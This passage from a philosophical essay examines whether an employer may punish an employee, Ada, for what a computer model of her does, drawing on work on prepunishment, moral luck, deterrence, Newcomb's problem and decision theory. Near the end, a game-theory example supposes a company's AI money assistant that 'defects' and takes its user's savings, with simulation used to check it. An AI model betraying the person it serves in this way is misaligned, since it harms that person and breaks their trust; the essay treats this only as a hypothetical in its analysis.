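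Even on his explanation, the supplier pays compensation but isn't condemned. By analogy, the firm might have a case for asking Ada for a $500 deposit, which it could return on Saturday if the money was still in the vault. If it recorded her as a thief, it couldn't restore her reputation so easily.

### Censure before the offence

Some philosophers think that the main purpose of punishment is to communicate censure, so that offenders recognise the wrong they have done. In *Pre-punishment, communicative theories of punishment, and compatibilism*, Bill Wringe argues that this view explains our intuitions against prepunishment, whether or not determinism is true.

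One version of the objection is that people can feel remorse only for past acts. Kaiserman points out that "I regret what I'm about to do" sounds natural, and that even if remorse is limited to past acts, people could have a similar feeling about future ones. He takes more seriously the worry that prepunishment cannot reform anyone, since we know that the person will go on to offend. He replies that most people would still punish a terrorist who was certain never to repent. He also imagines Algy meeting road accident victims during his punishment and sincerely coming to believe that speeding is wrong, while knowing that he will speed again when he is late.

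This is believable, but Algy speeds regularly, so much of what he regrets may be in the past, and the censure can refer to that. If Ada has never stolen anything, the employer can tell her on Monday that she has stolen, which is false, or that she will steal, which is true but is a prediction. She can still ask what she has done to deserve his condemnation.

In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, the legal scholar Lucia Zedner argues that prepunishment allows people to be censured before they deserve it and "tramples on the presumption of innocence." If the presumption is a rule about proof, New could answer that we have already assumed the employer has proof. But the presumption may also require us to treat people as innocent until they have done something wrong. In that case, a perfect prediction doesn't satisfy it, and Zedner's objection is close to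 Smilansky's.

Zedner also warns against letting thought experiments that assume perfect foresight influence public policy, because real officials don't have it. She cites Britain's Terrorism Act 2006, under which someone who buys a map or a railway timetable can face life imprisonment if he means to use it to prepare an act of terrorism. Such laws at least require a present intention and some conduct, whereas a model of Ada could predict a theft before she intended it or did anything towards it.

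### Causing or preventing the offence

So far, we have assumed that punishing Ada on Monday doesn't affect what she does on Friday. But suppose the punishment is only a reprimand, and it makes her so angry that she steals the $500 in revenge. Kaiserman describes a similar case in which Jim locks Rosie up for a future assault, and she assaults him when he lets her out because he locked her up. Jim then declares that she has already served her sentence. Kaiserman agrees that this is absurd, but thinks the absurdity usually lies in Jim's reasoning. To know that Rosie would attack him, Jim would have to know that he was going to punish her, but he was supposed to be still deciding whether to do so. If an oracle had told him about the assault without mentioning its cause, the case would be tragic but coherent.

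Kearns argues that a punishment can't be justified if it provokes the offence. Kaiserman replies that a punishment counts as provocation only if it was already wrong, and whether it was wrong is the point in dispute. But then the employer can't use Friday's theft to settle that point, because a theft that he caused by accusing Ada doesn't show that he was right to accuse her.

Lake worries that prepunishment may also give people a licence to offend, because someone who has already been punished for a crime seems entitled to commit it. Williams thinks prepunishment entitles that person only to avoid a second punishment. Punishment after a crime doesn't mean the offender was entitled to commit it, and neither does punishment beforehand.

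The employer's actual threat raises the opposite problem, since dismissing Ada on Monday would prevent the theft. Philosophers have often used "prepunishment" for measures that prevent the offence, including preventive detention (locking people up to stop them from offending). Kaiserman thinks this is a mistake because if the crime never happens, there is nothing to punish. Milevski likewise separates "strong" prepunishment, which makes the crime impossible, from "weak" prepunishment, which leaves the person able to commit it, and says that only the weak kind could be punishment.

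Preventing harm can still be a good reason to restrict someone, but it is a different justification with different limits. Williams says that someone who thinks in terms of desert should regard the detained person as innocent, compensate him or keep the inconvenience to a minimum, and release him once the date of the predicted crime has passed. Yaffe adds that preventing the crime counts in favour of a preventive measure but against a punishment. If Ada steals after the employer has punished her, he can at least say that she came to deserve it, but if the punishment stops her from stealing, she never comes to deserve it.

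Kaiserman concludes that prepunishment is not wrong in principle, but his arguments clearly support it only under two conditions. The punisher must know beyond reasonable doubt that the person will commit the offence, which includes knowing that he can't or won't prevent it. He must also know that he won't be able to justifiably punish her afterwards. Ada's dismissal doesn't meet the first condition because it stops the theft, and it normally wouldn't meet the second because the firm could still punish her on Saturday.

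We can change the story to satisfy both. Suppose the firm can't keep Ada out of the vault, and she will leave the country for good on Friday night. On Monday, the employer enters a formal reprimand for theft on her record but lets her keep her job until Friday. Kaiserman's argument would allow this if the employer knew that she would steal. But the employer would then have a reason to hope that she steals. If he discovered on Thursday that he could lock the vault after all, locking it would make Ada innocent of the theft for which he had already punished her. Williams thinks that a defender of prepunishment would have to call locking the vault wrong, and that this is absurd, because the authorities ought to prevent crimes whenever they can.

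## Punishing a person for what they would have done

Suppose the employer locks the vault after all and pays the wages by bank transfer. Ada now won't steal the $500, even if the model was right about her, so he can accuse her only of what she would have done. He needs the second half of premise (3\*), that whoever would do X is liable to punishment for it. Modellers will often need it, because a simulation can place people in situations they will never face. If that half of the premise is true, people can have counterfactual guilt, which is guilt for what they would have done in circumstances that never arose.

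### Zimmerman's argument from luck

Suppose another branch of the firm kept its vault open, and a clerk named Hugo went in alone and took an extra $500. Ada would have done the same, but her branch changed how it paid people. Neither clerk had any say in how their branch paid them. It can seem unfair to call Hugo a thief and Ada innocent when the only difference between them is luck.

Michael Zimmerman developed this thought into a theory in 2002. It starts from what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle, that people can be morally judged for something only as far as it was within their control. Applied to Ada, the argument runs:

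- (a) If two people differ only in factors beyond their control, they are equally blameworthy.
- (b) Ada and Hugo differ only in such factors, because she would freely have stolen in his position.
- (c) Hugo is blameworthy.
- (d) So Ada is as blameworthy as Hugo.

In Zimmerman's example, George shoots and kills his target, while Georg would have done the same if a truck hadn't blocked his view. Zimmerman considers them equally blameworthy. He thinks this holds even if Georg never tried, because he was too timid or because he was deaf and didn't hear the insults that would have enraged him. Zimmerman thinks the two are responsible to the same degree, even though George is responsible for a death and Georg may be responsible for nothing.

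Hanna (2012), in *Moral Luck Defended*, calls this strategy the "counterfactual gambit" and explains why opponents of moral luck need it. If they made Ada and Hugo equal by lowering Hugo's blame to match hers, nobody would be to blame for anything they did, because every wrongdoer might have lacked the opportunity. Zimmerman instead raises Ada's blame to match Hugo's.

Norvin Richards suggests that we don't usually blame people like Ada because we rarely know what someone would have done, and their actual conduct is often our best evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richards thinks this ignorance limits how we may treat people but doesn't change what they deserve. This view helps the employer, who claims that his model supplies the missing knowledge.

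Even if Zimmerman is right, the employer would also need to show that people may be punished according to how blameworthy they are, whether or not they have committed an offence. Punishment is for an offence, and on Zimmerman's account there may be no act for which Ada is responsible. The employer could say that her moral record is as bad as a thief's, but he couldn't truthfully say that she had stolen anything.

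### Whether luck can affect blame

One reply rejects premise (a). In *Against Luck-Free Moral Responsibility*, Hartman discusses two judges who would both freely take a bribe if offered one, but only one of them gets an offer. Zimmerman thinks it would be unfair to blame the judge who gets the offer more than the other. Hartman answers that we can hold both judges to the same standard, under which people are blameworthy only for what actually happens in their lives. The two sides disagree about whether this standard leaves out something relevant, so calling the standard unfair doesn't settle the matter.

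Hanna argues that we can reject (a) and still accept that blame requires control. Hugo controlled whether he took the money, so we can blame him for taking it, but it doesn't follow that everyone who would have taken it is equally blameworthy. Tiffany separates responsibility from the wrongness of the act. How much blame someone deserves depends on both, so a person who lacked the opportunity to do something terrible may deserve less blame.

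Philip Swenson has suggested a way to treat people fairly without giving them counterfactual guilt. Suppose that when Hugo enters the vault, there is a 90% chance that he will leave the extra money alone. He would deserve 10 units of praise for leaving it and 90 units of blame for taking it. His expected desert is then

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0,

the same as Ada's if she never enters. So the vault gives Hugo no unfair disadvantage in advance, and his own choice determines what he comes to deserve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these numbers for someone who may rescue a drowning child. It is unclear why praise and blame should always balance so neatly, but if they do, we can be fair to Hugo without convicting Ada.

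### Whether there is a fact about what Ada would do

Premise (b) assumes a definite truth about what Ada would freely have done. Hartman gives reasons to doubt that there is one if free choices are undetermined. Two possible histories could be exactly alike until Ada reaches the money, and she could take it in one and leave it in the other. Nothing about the actual Ada seems to determine which would have happened. Her character might make one choice more likely, but Zimmerman allows people to be blameworthy for acts that would have been out of character.

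The problem is less serious if earlier events determine our choices, because a full description of the situation would then settle what Ada would do in it. But nobody controls the distant past or the laws of nature, so, as Hartman points out, anyone who blames people for determined acts already accepts that factors beyond a person's control can affect blame. They then have less reason to deny that luck in opportunities can affect it too.

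Zimmerman's fallback argument uses probabilities. If there was a 99% chance that Georg would have killed his target, then either he is 99% as responsible as George, or there is a 99% chance that he is equally responsible. Zimmerman leans towards the second answer. An employer could use this argument if its model of an employee steals in 990 of 1,000 runs. But Hanna imagines a case in which Georg gets a clear shot and decides not to fire. He surely isn't 99% as responsible as a murderer, even though he would probably have fired. If his decision clears him, he was almost as guilty as a murderer until he absolved himself by not killing anyone, which Hanna finds absurd.

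Ada would still be unwise to rest her whole defence on this point. As Hartman accepts, we seem to know some of what we and the people close to us would do, and we rely on that knowledge when we plan.

### Weakness and wrongdoing

In Hanna's best counterexample, Jimmy has promised his spouse to stop eating at the local McDonald's. He knows he would give in if he drove past while it was open, so he avoids driving past. Ada might likewise ask for a bank transfer because she knows the vault would tempt her. A simulation of her alone with the money would show her stealing it. The real Ada would have done exactly what a conscientious person with her weakness should do, but counterfactual guilt would make her as blameworthy as a thief.

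A defender might limit counterfactual guilt to situations that the person has no power to enter or avoid. Hanna replies that the restaurant's permanent closure would then make Jimmy as guilty as a promise-breaker, because he could no longer choose whether to drive past it while it was open.

The model more plausibly reveals something about Ada's character. Philosophers distinguish judging that someone has a vice from blaming them for an act. If Ada is greedier than her colleagues, the employer may reasonably think less of her and keep her away from cash. But her greed doesn't make her guilty of theft, since some greedy people never steal.

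The distinction also affects what blame could communicate. In Hartman's example, Charles would gamble away the family's savings if he lost his job. He keeps the job, thinks such gambling is morally repugnant and has never planned it. His wife, Jan, learns what he would have done and resents him for it. Hartman thinks her resentment is absurd because nothing in Charles's actual psychology calls for protest.

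Greene (2022), in *The Real-Life Issue of Prepunishment*, is more sympathetic to such reactions. He suggests that someone who learned that he would have murdered his spouse might feel shame and self-condemnation, something like remorse. That seems right, but people can be ashamed of what they are like without being guilty of an offence. Ada could be horrified by the recording and still object to being dismissed for theft.

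### The rebellious son and the unbaptised infants

Daniel Statman thought New's position would allow punishment for bad character alone. He traced the position's appeal to the denial of moral luck. If what people deserve doesn't depend on what they actually do, there is no need to wait until they do it to punish them. According to Greene, Statman still rejects prepunishment because humans know too little to practise it.

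Statman also discusses a Talmudic precedent. Deuteronomy prescribes death for a "stubborn and rebellious son" who is a glutton and a drunkard. Sefaria's *English Explanation of Mishnah Sanhedrin.8.5* explains that the Mishnah, an early collection of rabbinic law, justifies this penalty by how the boy will turn out: "let him die innocent and let him not die guilty." The Talmud, in a passage reproduced by the Wexner Foundation (2022), denies that he dies for a sin he has already committed. A commentary quoted in Sefaria's *Rabbis Against Children Getting Stoned* says he is expected to squander his father's property and then rob people at the crossroads.

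Rabbi Yitzḥak, however, taught that people are judged only by their deeds at the time of judgement, as quoted in Sefaria's *Redemption in a moment*. His example was Ishmael, whom God saved from dying of thirst in the desert. In a related story in The Rabbi Sacks Legacy's *stubborn and rebellious sons*, the angels object that Ishmael will one day kill God's children with thirst, and God answers that he judges people only as they are at the moment. One rabbinic tradition holds that no rebellious son ever existed, although Rabbi Yonatan claimed to have sat on the grave of one, according to My Jewish Learning's *Sanhedrin 71*.

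Even taken literally, the Mishnah's reason counts against the idea that a person is guilty of crimes they would have committed. Killing the boy early can let him die innocent only if he isn't already guilty of his future robberies.

Augustine made a similar argument in the early fifth century, in *A Treatise on the Predestination of the Saints*. Some Christians had suggested that God treats infants who die according to how they would have lived. Augustine replied that Paul had written of judgement for what each person "has done" and had not added "or would have done." He also argued that future merits which will never exist are not merits, and that if God could justly punish sins the infants would have committed, he could just as well forgive those sins.

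Augustine then cited a biblical verse about a man whom God took away "lest wickedness should alter his understanding." Dying early would not have helped him if God judged him for the wickedness he had escaped. Similarly, locking the vault can save Ada from becoming a thief only if she isn't one already.

Augustine thought that infants who died unbaptised were justly condemned for original sin, inherited from Adam. But his argument against judging them by the lives they would have lived doesn't depend on that doctrine. It also doesn't depend on Statman's worry about human ignorance, because Augustine believed that God had perfect foreknowledge.

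### Punishing attempts

Greene argues that courts already punish some people for what they would have done. In his example, John's friends tell the police that he is plotting to kill his ex-wife, Joan. Detectives follow him and arrest him as he approaches her house with a gun. John has hurt nobody, but a court could convict him of attempted murder. On what Greene calls the counterfactual interpretation, the law punishes John because he would have killed Joan, or at least tried to, if the detectives hadn't stopped him. On the actual interpretation, it punishes him for setting out to kill her.

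The Model Penal Code, from which many American states borrow, requires two things for an attempt: an intention to commit the crime and a "substantial step" towards it, such as lying in wait for the victim. Greene finds several signs that the step may matter only as evidence of what the person would have done. Under the code, courts acquit people who voluntarily and completely give up the crime, even after taking the step. The code generally grades attempts as seriously as completed crimes, and prosecutors don't charge someone with both. Some courts also ask whether the person would probably have gone through with it. Greene acknowledges that supporters of the actual interpretation can explain much of this too, for example by saying that someone who gives up a murder may have done wrong but no longer needs punishing. Greene claims only that the counterfactual interpretation best describes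 some convictions.

We can test whether the step matters by changing John's case. Suppose John has never considered killing Joan, but would kill her if he learned a secret that he will never learn. He would not be guilty of attempted murder under any of the legal tests Greene discusses. Now suppose John is at her door with the gun, but a perfect model shows that he would have lost his nerve a second later. Many people would still want to convict him, because he went there to kill her. If they are right, his conduct bears on his guilt directly, and not only as evidence of what he would have done.

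Greene also considers a hybrid view, on which the law punishes people for what they would have done, but only if they formed the intention and took a step toward carrying it out. Even that view wouldn't support punishing Ada, who has done neither. In Greene's science-fiction version, mutants who can predict the future replace John's friends and the detectives, but John is still plotting the murder when the police arrive.

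The employer might argue that if a substantial step is only evidence, his model could replace it. But this assumes that the counterfactual interpretation is correct, and the fact that courts follow a practice doesn't make it just. Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan agree that the law punishes people for counterfactuals, but they think it should stop. Greene takes no firm position on whether prepunishment is wrong.

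### Searching for a temptation

So far, the employer has tested only the vault. A modeller could instead try thousands of temptations, varying the sum, the chance of being caught and how desperately Ada needs the money, until her model steals. Suppose the model wrongly shows her stealing in 1 of every 1,000 scenarios, and these errors are independent of one another. The chance of at least one false theft in *n* scenarios is

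1 − 0.999ⁿ.

After 3,000 scenarios, the chance of at least one theft is about 95%. If the employer reports the theft without mentioning the other 2,999 scenarios, the recording will look far more incriminating than it is.

A perfect model would not predict thefts that a person would never commit, but it would still identify the pressure under which that person really would do wrong. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told 40 men to give another person increasingly severe electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Of the 40 men, 26 continued to the highest level. Jerry Burger's partial replication, published in 2009, stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, and 70% of the participants were prepared to go on. Some of Milgram's participants may have suspected that the shocks were fake, so his result may exaggerate how many people would knowingly hurt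 someone. Even so, if the 40 men were typical, most people who have never been in such an experiment would have obeyed too. On Zimmerman's view, those people are as blameworthy as the men who obeyed.

Milgram used only one kind of pressure, but a modeller can try any number. Zimmerman accepts that his view "opens up the floodgates," making people responsible for countless things they would have done. Hartman objects that our actual choices would then make only a trivial difference to how blameworthy we are overall. On Zimmerman's view, a lifetime of honest behaviour would hardly improve Ada's record.

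Rik Peels tries to limit this kind of blame to what a person would have done in circumstances that could easily have arisen. This would exclude a scenario in which kidnappers order Ada to rob the vault, but not Friday's visit, which was already planned. It would also exclude Hanna's example of Jenny, who lives in a peaceful, isolated utopia but would collaborate with a tyranny like Nazi Germany. Hartman replies that some ordinary people could easily have faced terrible temptations. His example is Ben, an average man whose parents could easily have died in a plane crash caused by faulty maintenance. If they had, he would have murdered several airline workers in revenge. On Peels's view, Ben is blameworthy because he would have killed the workers, even though his parents are alive.

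The employer's search also leaves out anything good that Ada would have done. Zimmerman gives people credit for the good they would have done as well as blame for the bad, so a fair search would have to include scenarios with burning buildings, lost wallets and drowning children. If the model predicts that Ada would steal in one scenario and risk her life for a stranger in another, the employer can't count only the theft.

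Someone with enough of his messages could run the same kind of search on him, looking for a sum of money, a debt or a threat that would make him steal from his own firm. If one successful temptation were enough to make a person liable, the modeller could first choose whom to punish and then find an offence. Police who entrap a suspect must at least get the real person to commit a crime, whereas the employer only has to keep changing the simulation until the simulated person commits one.

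## Whether threats based on a model deter

A consequentialist could agree that Ada has done nothing wrong and still defend her employer. If dismissing people whose models steal kept enough others honest, the benefits might outweigh the harm to her. New, Smilansky and Statman disagreed about whether prepunishment is just, but all three accepted that it could be useful in the same way as ordinary punishment. *The Consequentialist Problem with Prepunishment* argues that prepunishment doesn't deter people in the way ordinary punishment does.

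### Nothing left to fear on Friday

Greene imagines an employee alone with the money in MegaTech's vault on a Friday. She would like to take more than her wages, but she wouldn't if there were the slightest risk of punishment. On Monday, MegaTech fired the employees it predicted would steal. She still has her job, and nothing she does now can change what happened on Monday, so she takes the extra money.

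MegaTech predicts that an employee would steal on Friday if it left her alone, so it fires her on Monday. She protests that she had no plan to steal and that the money wouldn't be worth the risk. She is telling the truth, but on Friday there would have been no risk. She would have had a better reason to be honest at a firm that caught only a few thieves, but did so after the theft.

The same problem arises if the punishment doesn't prevent the theft. Greene imagines MegaTech giving predicted thieves six lashes on Monday and then letting them into the vault, where they face no further punishment. Punishing only people who already intend to steal doesn't help either, because it gives people a reason not to form the intention on Monday but no reason to leave the money on Friday.

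The threat can still affect people who hear about it before the firm makes its predictions. They could try to become people who wouldn't steal even if they could get away with it. Or they could put the money out of their own reach, which Greene calls self-binding, as Ada would by asking for a bank transfer. Ordinary punishment requires less of people, because they can go on wanting the money as long as they fear the consequences of taking it.

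Greene distinguishes three responses to an ordinary threat of punishment. Willing compliers would obey the rule without the threat, grudging compliers obey only because of it, and the noncompliant disobey anyway. Suppose MegaTech has 100 employees, of whom 60 are willing compliers, 30 are grudging compliers and 10 are noncompliant. If the firm credibly threatens to punish thieves afterwards, only 10 people steal. If it relies entirely on perfect predictions, it fires 40 people, including 30 whom an ordinary threat would have stopped from stealing. Greene expects convictions to rise sharply under a system like this, unlike in "The Minority Report," the Philip K. Dick story that inspired the example, where there are very few convictions because people know that the police would foresee their crimes.

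A firm could also combine the two methods. If it catches a proportion *x* of would-be thieves beforehand and a proportion *y* of the rest after they steal, it punishes this proportion of them in total:

*x* + (1 − *x*)*y*.

Greene compares three such systems.

| Caught beforehand | Caught afterwards | Punished overall | Risk a thief accepts on Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 80% | 10% | 82% | 10% |
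| 10% | 80% | 82% | 80% |

The last two systems punish the same share of the people willing to steal, but different people are willing to steal under each. Under the second, anyone who would run a 10% risk on Friday has an 82% chance of punishment. Many of these people are grudging compliers, who would not have stolen if they had faced the 82% risk when they decided. Under the third, only people who would run an 80% risk are in danger of punishment. Greene therefore recommends keeping the chance of punishment far higher afterwards than beforehand.

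The other remedy is to require a "substantial step", as the law of attempts does. Suppose John would murder his ex-wife if he had a gun and could get away with it. If the police can arrest him on a prediction they made before he went to the gun shop, nothing he does in the shop can change that prediction, so the threat of arrest gives him no reason to leave without a gun. If they can use only predictions made after he buys a gun, he can avoid arrest by not buying one.

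MegaTech could similarly ignore its predictions about an employee, Ada, until she actually copied the vault key. It would not be enough for a simulated Ada to copy it, because the real Ada would have had no chance to protect herself by leaving the key alone.

Greene accepts that prepunishment might still do more good than harm if it prevented enough crime. That depends partly on how many people are grudging compliers and how good they are at binding themselves.

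### Deterrence before the moment of choice

Kaiserman thinks this kind of objection is partly right, but argues that prepunishment could still deter people at an earlier stage. He means only punishments that don't prevent the crime.

He divides people who commit a crime such as murder into four groups, by whether the authorities could convict them before the crime, after it, both or neither. Suppose someone thinks that if she committed a murder, her chances of being in each group would be as follows.

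| Group | Could they convict her beforehand? | Could they convict her afterwards? | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | 0.2 |
| 2 | Yes | No | 0.3 |
| 3 | No | Yes | 0.1 |
| 4 | No | No | 0.4 |

If the authorities only punish people afterwards, they will punish her if she is in group 1 or group 3, so her expected chance of punishment is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. If they also prepunish everyone in group 2, whom they could not otherwise punish, it rises to 0.6.

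But if she is about to pull the trigger and nobody has punished her, she can rule out group 2. The other three groups have a total probability of 0.7, so her chance of punishment is now 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. That is lower than 0.6 but still higher than the 0.3 she would face without prepunishment.

Kaiserman points out that the authorities could achieve this last effect without punishing anyone in advance. They could send everyone in group 2 a letter saying that the recipient will commit a crime and escape punishment for it. Anyone who hadn't received a letter could then rule out being in group 2 and reach the same figure of 0.43. Recipients would know that they could offend safely, but the authorities already know that these people will offend.

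So the justification for prepunishment has to come from an earlier stage, when the comparison is between 0.6 and 0.3. Kaiserman suggests that the higher figure would discourage people from conspiring, keeping bad company or letting resentments fester. It would also give parents and teachers more reason to steer children away from crime.

This is compatible with much of what Greene says, because Greene and Kaiserman both think prepunishment influences people mainly before they are on the verge of a crime. They disagree partly about which system to consider. In Greene's worst case, prepunishment replaces ordinary punishment, while Kaiserman keeps ordinary punishment and adds prepunishment only where ordinary punishment would fail. Neither argument helps Ada's employer much, because if she first hears of the policy when he dismisses her, it can't have improved her habits.

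### A model that has not heard the threat

The deterrent threat, "Steal and I will punish you," avoids Greene's problem because Ada still has something to fear on Friday. But the employer can't learn from his simulation whether this threat will work. He put the model alone in a vault and said nothing about punishment, so at best he has learned what Ada would do if nobody threatened her. If she is a grudging complier, an accurate model of her will steal even though the threat will keep her from stealing.

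To find out what difference the threat makes, he would have to run the model twice, once without the threat and once with it.

| Without the threat | With the threat | What the runs suggest about Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the $500 | Leaves the $500 | She doesn't need a threat |
| Takes the $500 | Leaves the $500 | The threat would keep her honest |
| Takes the $500 | Takes the $500 | The threat would fail |
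| Leaves the $500 | Takes the $500 | The threat would provoke her |

The threat protects the money only in the second case. Someone who looked only at the first run could not tell that case from the third, where the employer needs a lock. They might therefore threaten Ada when doing nothing would have been safer.

If the employer plans to punish people for what their models do, there is another reason the threat has to enter the model. Suppose he announces this policy a week in advance, and Ada sincerely resolves never to take more than her wages. If he builds the model from her old messages and the model contains no information about the policy, her resolution can't affect the result. The model still steals, and he dismisses her. A threat can't deter Ada from stealing if her decision not to steal makes no difference to whether he punishes her.

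The employer could add her latest messages and include the policy in the model's instructions. Yet the simulated Ada might then reach the simulated Friday, notice that she still has her job and conclude that she has nothing to fear. Whether the threat would deter her depends on how she would reason at that point, and philosophers disagree about how she should.

### Newcomb's problem

The disagreement is clearest in Newcomb's problem, which Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both.

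Under causal decision theory, you should choose based on what your act would cause. You can't change what is in the opaque box now, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more whatever it contains, so you should take both.

Under evidential decision theory, you should choose the act that would be the best news about your situation. If you take only the opaque box, it is 99% likely to be full, so you can expect $990,000. If you take both boxes, you can expect only $11,000, so you should take only the opaque box.

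In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose an alternative theory of the same name. If you follow it, you also take one box, but for a different reason. You treat your decision as the output of a procedure and choose the output that would lead to the best result. An accurate predictor has, in effect, worked through the same procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare you and the predictor to calculators on opposite sides of the world, which give the same answer to the same sum if both work properly, although neither affects the other.

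The second and third theories lead to different choices when there is a correlation but no prediction. Suppose a lesion causes people both to enjoy smoking and to develop cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under a simple version of evidential decision theory, you should not smoke, because smoking would be a sign that you had the lesion. Functional decision theory allows you to smoke, because the lesion doesn't depend on your decision. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that supporters of evidential decision theory have a good reply to this example, but think that other cases reveal the same weakness.

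Greene notes that prepunishment creates problems closely related to Newcomb's problem. The version with the lashes is like Newcomb's problem when you can see into both boxes before you choose. The version with the firings is like Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver rescues a man from the desert only if she predicts that he will pay her when they reach town. By Friday, Ada knows that the firm didn't fire her on Monday. Under causal decision theory, she should take the money, because doing so can't change what happened on Monday. Evidential decision theory gives the same answer, because, given what she already knows, taking the money wouldn't be evidence that she was fired.

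Under functional decision theory, she should leave the money. If her way of deciding led her to take it, a firm that predicts well would probably have fired her on Monday. Suppose her job is worth $20,000 to her and the firm's prediction is right 60% of the time, whichever choice she makes. If she is someone who leaves the money, she can expect 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000. If she is someone who takes it, she can expect 0.4 × $20,500 = $8,200. So even a fairly poor prediction could deter her, provided she reasons this way when alone with the money.

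A threat based on a model of a person could deter her from stealing only if the model's prediction depends on how she decides. If the model predicts that she will steal because people her age often have debts, it would predict this whatever she decided, just as the lesion in the smoking lesion problem causes cancer whether or not the person smokes. Functional decision theory would then give her no reason to leave the money. Behavioural models may often be like this, since much of the output of current digital twins would be the same whoever they represented.

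None of this makes Ada guilty of what her model does. Two agents who use the same decision procedure make correlated choices. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent and her psychological twin who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. Functional decision theory tells the agent to cooperate because her twin will reason as she does. But each twin makes only her own choice. If someone uses one of the two calculators to falsify a tax return, the owner of the other hasn't committed fraud.

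### Blackmailing only those who would pay

The leverage threat, "Do as I say, or I will punish you for what your model did," benefits the employer if Ada gives in, whether or not it deters theft. A model can help the employer choose targets who will give in.

In the first section's example, Ada's overtime was worth $1,000 to her boss, and replacing her would cost him $2,000. Suppose 30% of his staff would give in to a threat. If he threatened everyone and carried out his threats against those who refused, he would lose an average of $1,100 per person. Now suppose he has a model of each person that includes the threat and predicts their response correctly 95% of the time, whether or not they would give in. If he threatens only those predicted to give in, about 89% of them will comply, and he will gain an average of about $670 per person threatened. So threatening people can become more profitable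 as models of them become more accurate.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider an extreme case called Mechanical Blackmail, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein described in 2015. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it starts. She doesn't want to ruin herself, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The victim receives a letter saying that the program is running, and must decide whether to pay.

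Under both causal and evidential decision theory, the victim should pay, because losing $1,000 is much better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this and therefore runs the program. The victim would have been better off if she had bound herself in advance to refuse. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse even without binding herself, because if her decision procedure leads her to refuse, the blackmailer foresees this and never runs the program.

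The same reasoning can apply when the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. Someone with a policy of refusing then loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than the $1,000 lost by paying. The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%, and above that rate paying is the better policy according to functional decision theory. If the overtime would cost Ada $1,000 worth of her time and her job is worth $20,000 to her, the two policies cost the same at an error rate of 5%. A crude model could err more often than that and make refusing the worse policy, because her employer would be too likely to threaten her even though she was going to refuse.

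Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects that the theory gives terrible advice to someone who has already received the threat. In his example, you can save yourself from ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is extremely reliable but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. People who refuse may rarely receive such threats, but you have already received one and can't change that.

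Yudkowsky and Soares answer objections like this by pointing out that people who follow their theory end up with more money on average. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we compare them. Among people already facing a blackmailer, those who pay do better, and those who refuse do better only if we also count the times blackmailers left them alone. He admits that neither side can prove its case from premises the other would accept.

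He also thinks that people can resist blackmail without a new decision theory. If Ada is so proud that she would rather lose her job than submit to her employer, refusing is the rational choice under causal decision theory. An accurate model of her would predict that she would refuse, so an employer who threatened only people likely to give in would leave her alone.

Schwarz has the stronger argument about what to do once the letter has arrived, if the victim won't face another one. But few employees can be sure of that. An employer who gets free overtime from Ada this month will probably model her again next month, and he will use her answer now as evidence.

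### When a simulation helps the person it represents

In Newcomb's problem the predictor follows a fixed rule, but a real modeller can decide whether a simulation is worth running, and the person he might simulate can take that into account. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, analyse games in which one player can give up some of their payoff to learn exactly what the other will do. They look for Nash equilibria, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone.

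In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage it. If Bobble cooperates, it and Alice make a profit of $50,000 and split it equally. If Bobble defects, it takes all $150,000. Without a simulation, Alice expects Bobble to defect and keeps her money in the bank.

Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant. If she always did, Bobble would always cooperate, so she would be tempted to save the fee, which would tempt Bobble to defect. In the new equilibrium, Bobble defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

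Kovařík and colleagues prove that when simulating the other player takes few resources, both players can do better in a wide class of games where only a lack of trust prevents cooperation. This outcome isn't guaranteed, since Alice, in the example, may still expect the worst and stay away. Ada could benefit similarly if her employer would otherwise refuse to give her a well-paid job with access to the vault.

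The result is less robust if the simulated player can act at random. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) considers a simulator who can learn the odds of each choice but not which one the other player will make. Suppose Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, who uses a robot to make his decisions. She gains $20,000 if the robot cooperates and loses the $100,000 if it doesn't. Once she has paid to simulate the robot, she will lend the money if its chance of cooperating is at least five in six. Bob therefore has no reason to make it more likely to cooperate than that. But then Alice can't expect to recover the cost of the simulation, so she neither runs it nor lends the money.

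The 2024 paper proves that if the simulated player sees the other's move before acting, this kind of simulation never makes possible an outcome that is better for both players. The proof assumes that the simulated player never chooses a response when another response would be better for both.

Cooperation can return if Alice can trust Bob partially. Suppose she can choose a safer arrangement in which each of them makes only $10,000 if the robot cooperates, but she loses only $25,000 if it doesn't. The robot then has to cooperate about 88% of the time to persuade her to choose full trust instead. If simulation is cheap enough, both of them can gain from it. Similarly, an employer who learned that Ada was probably honest could trust her with a smaller sum first.

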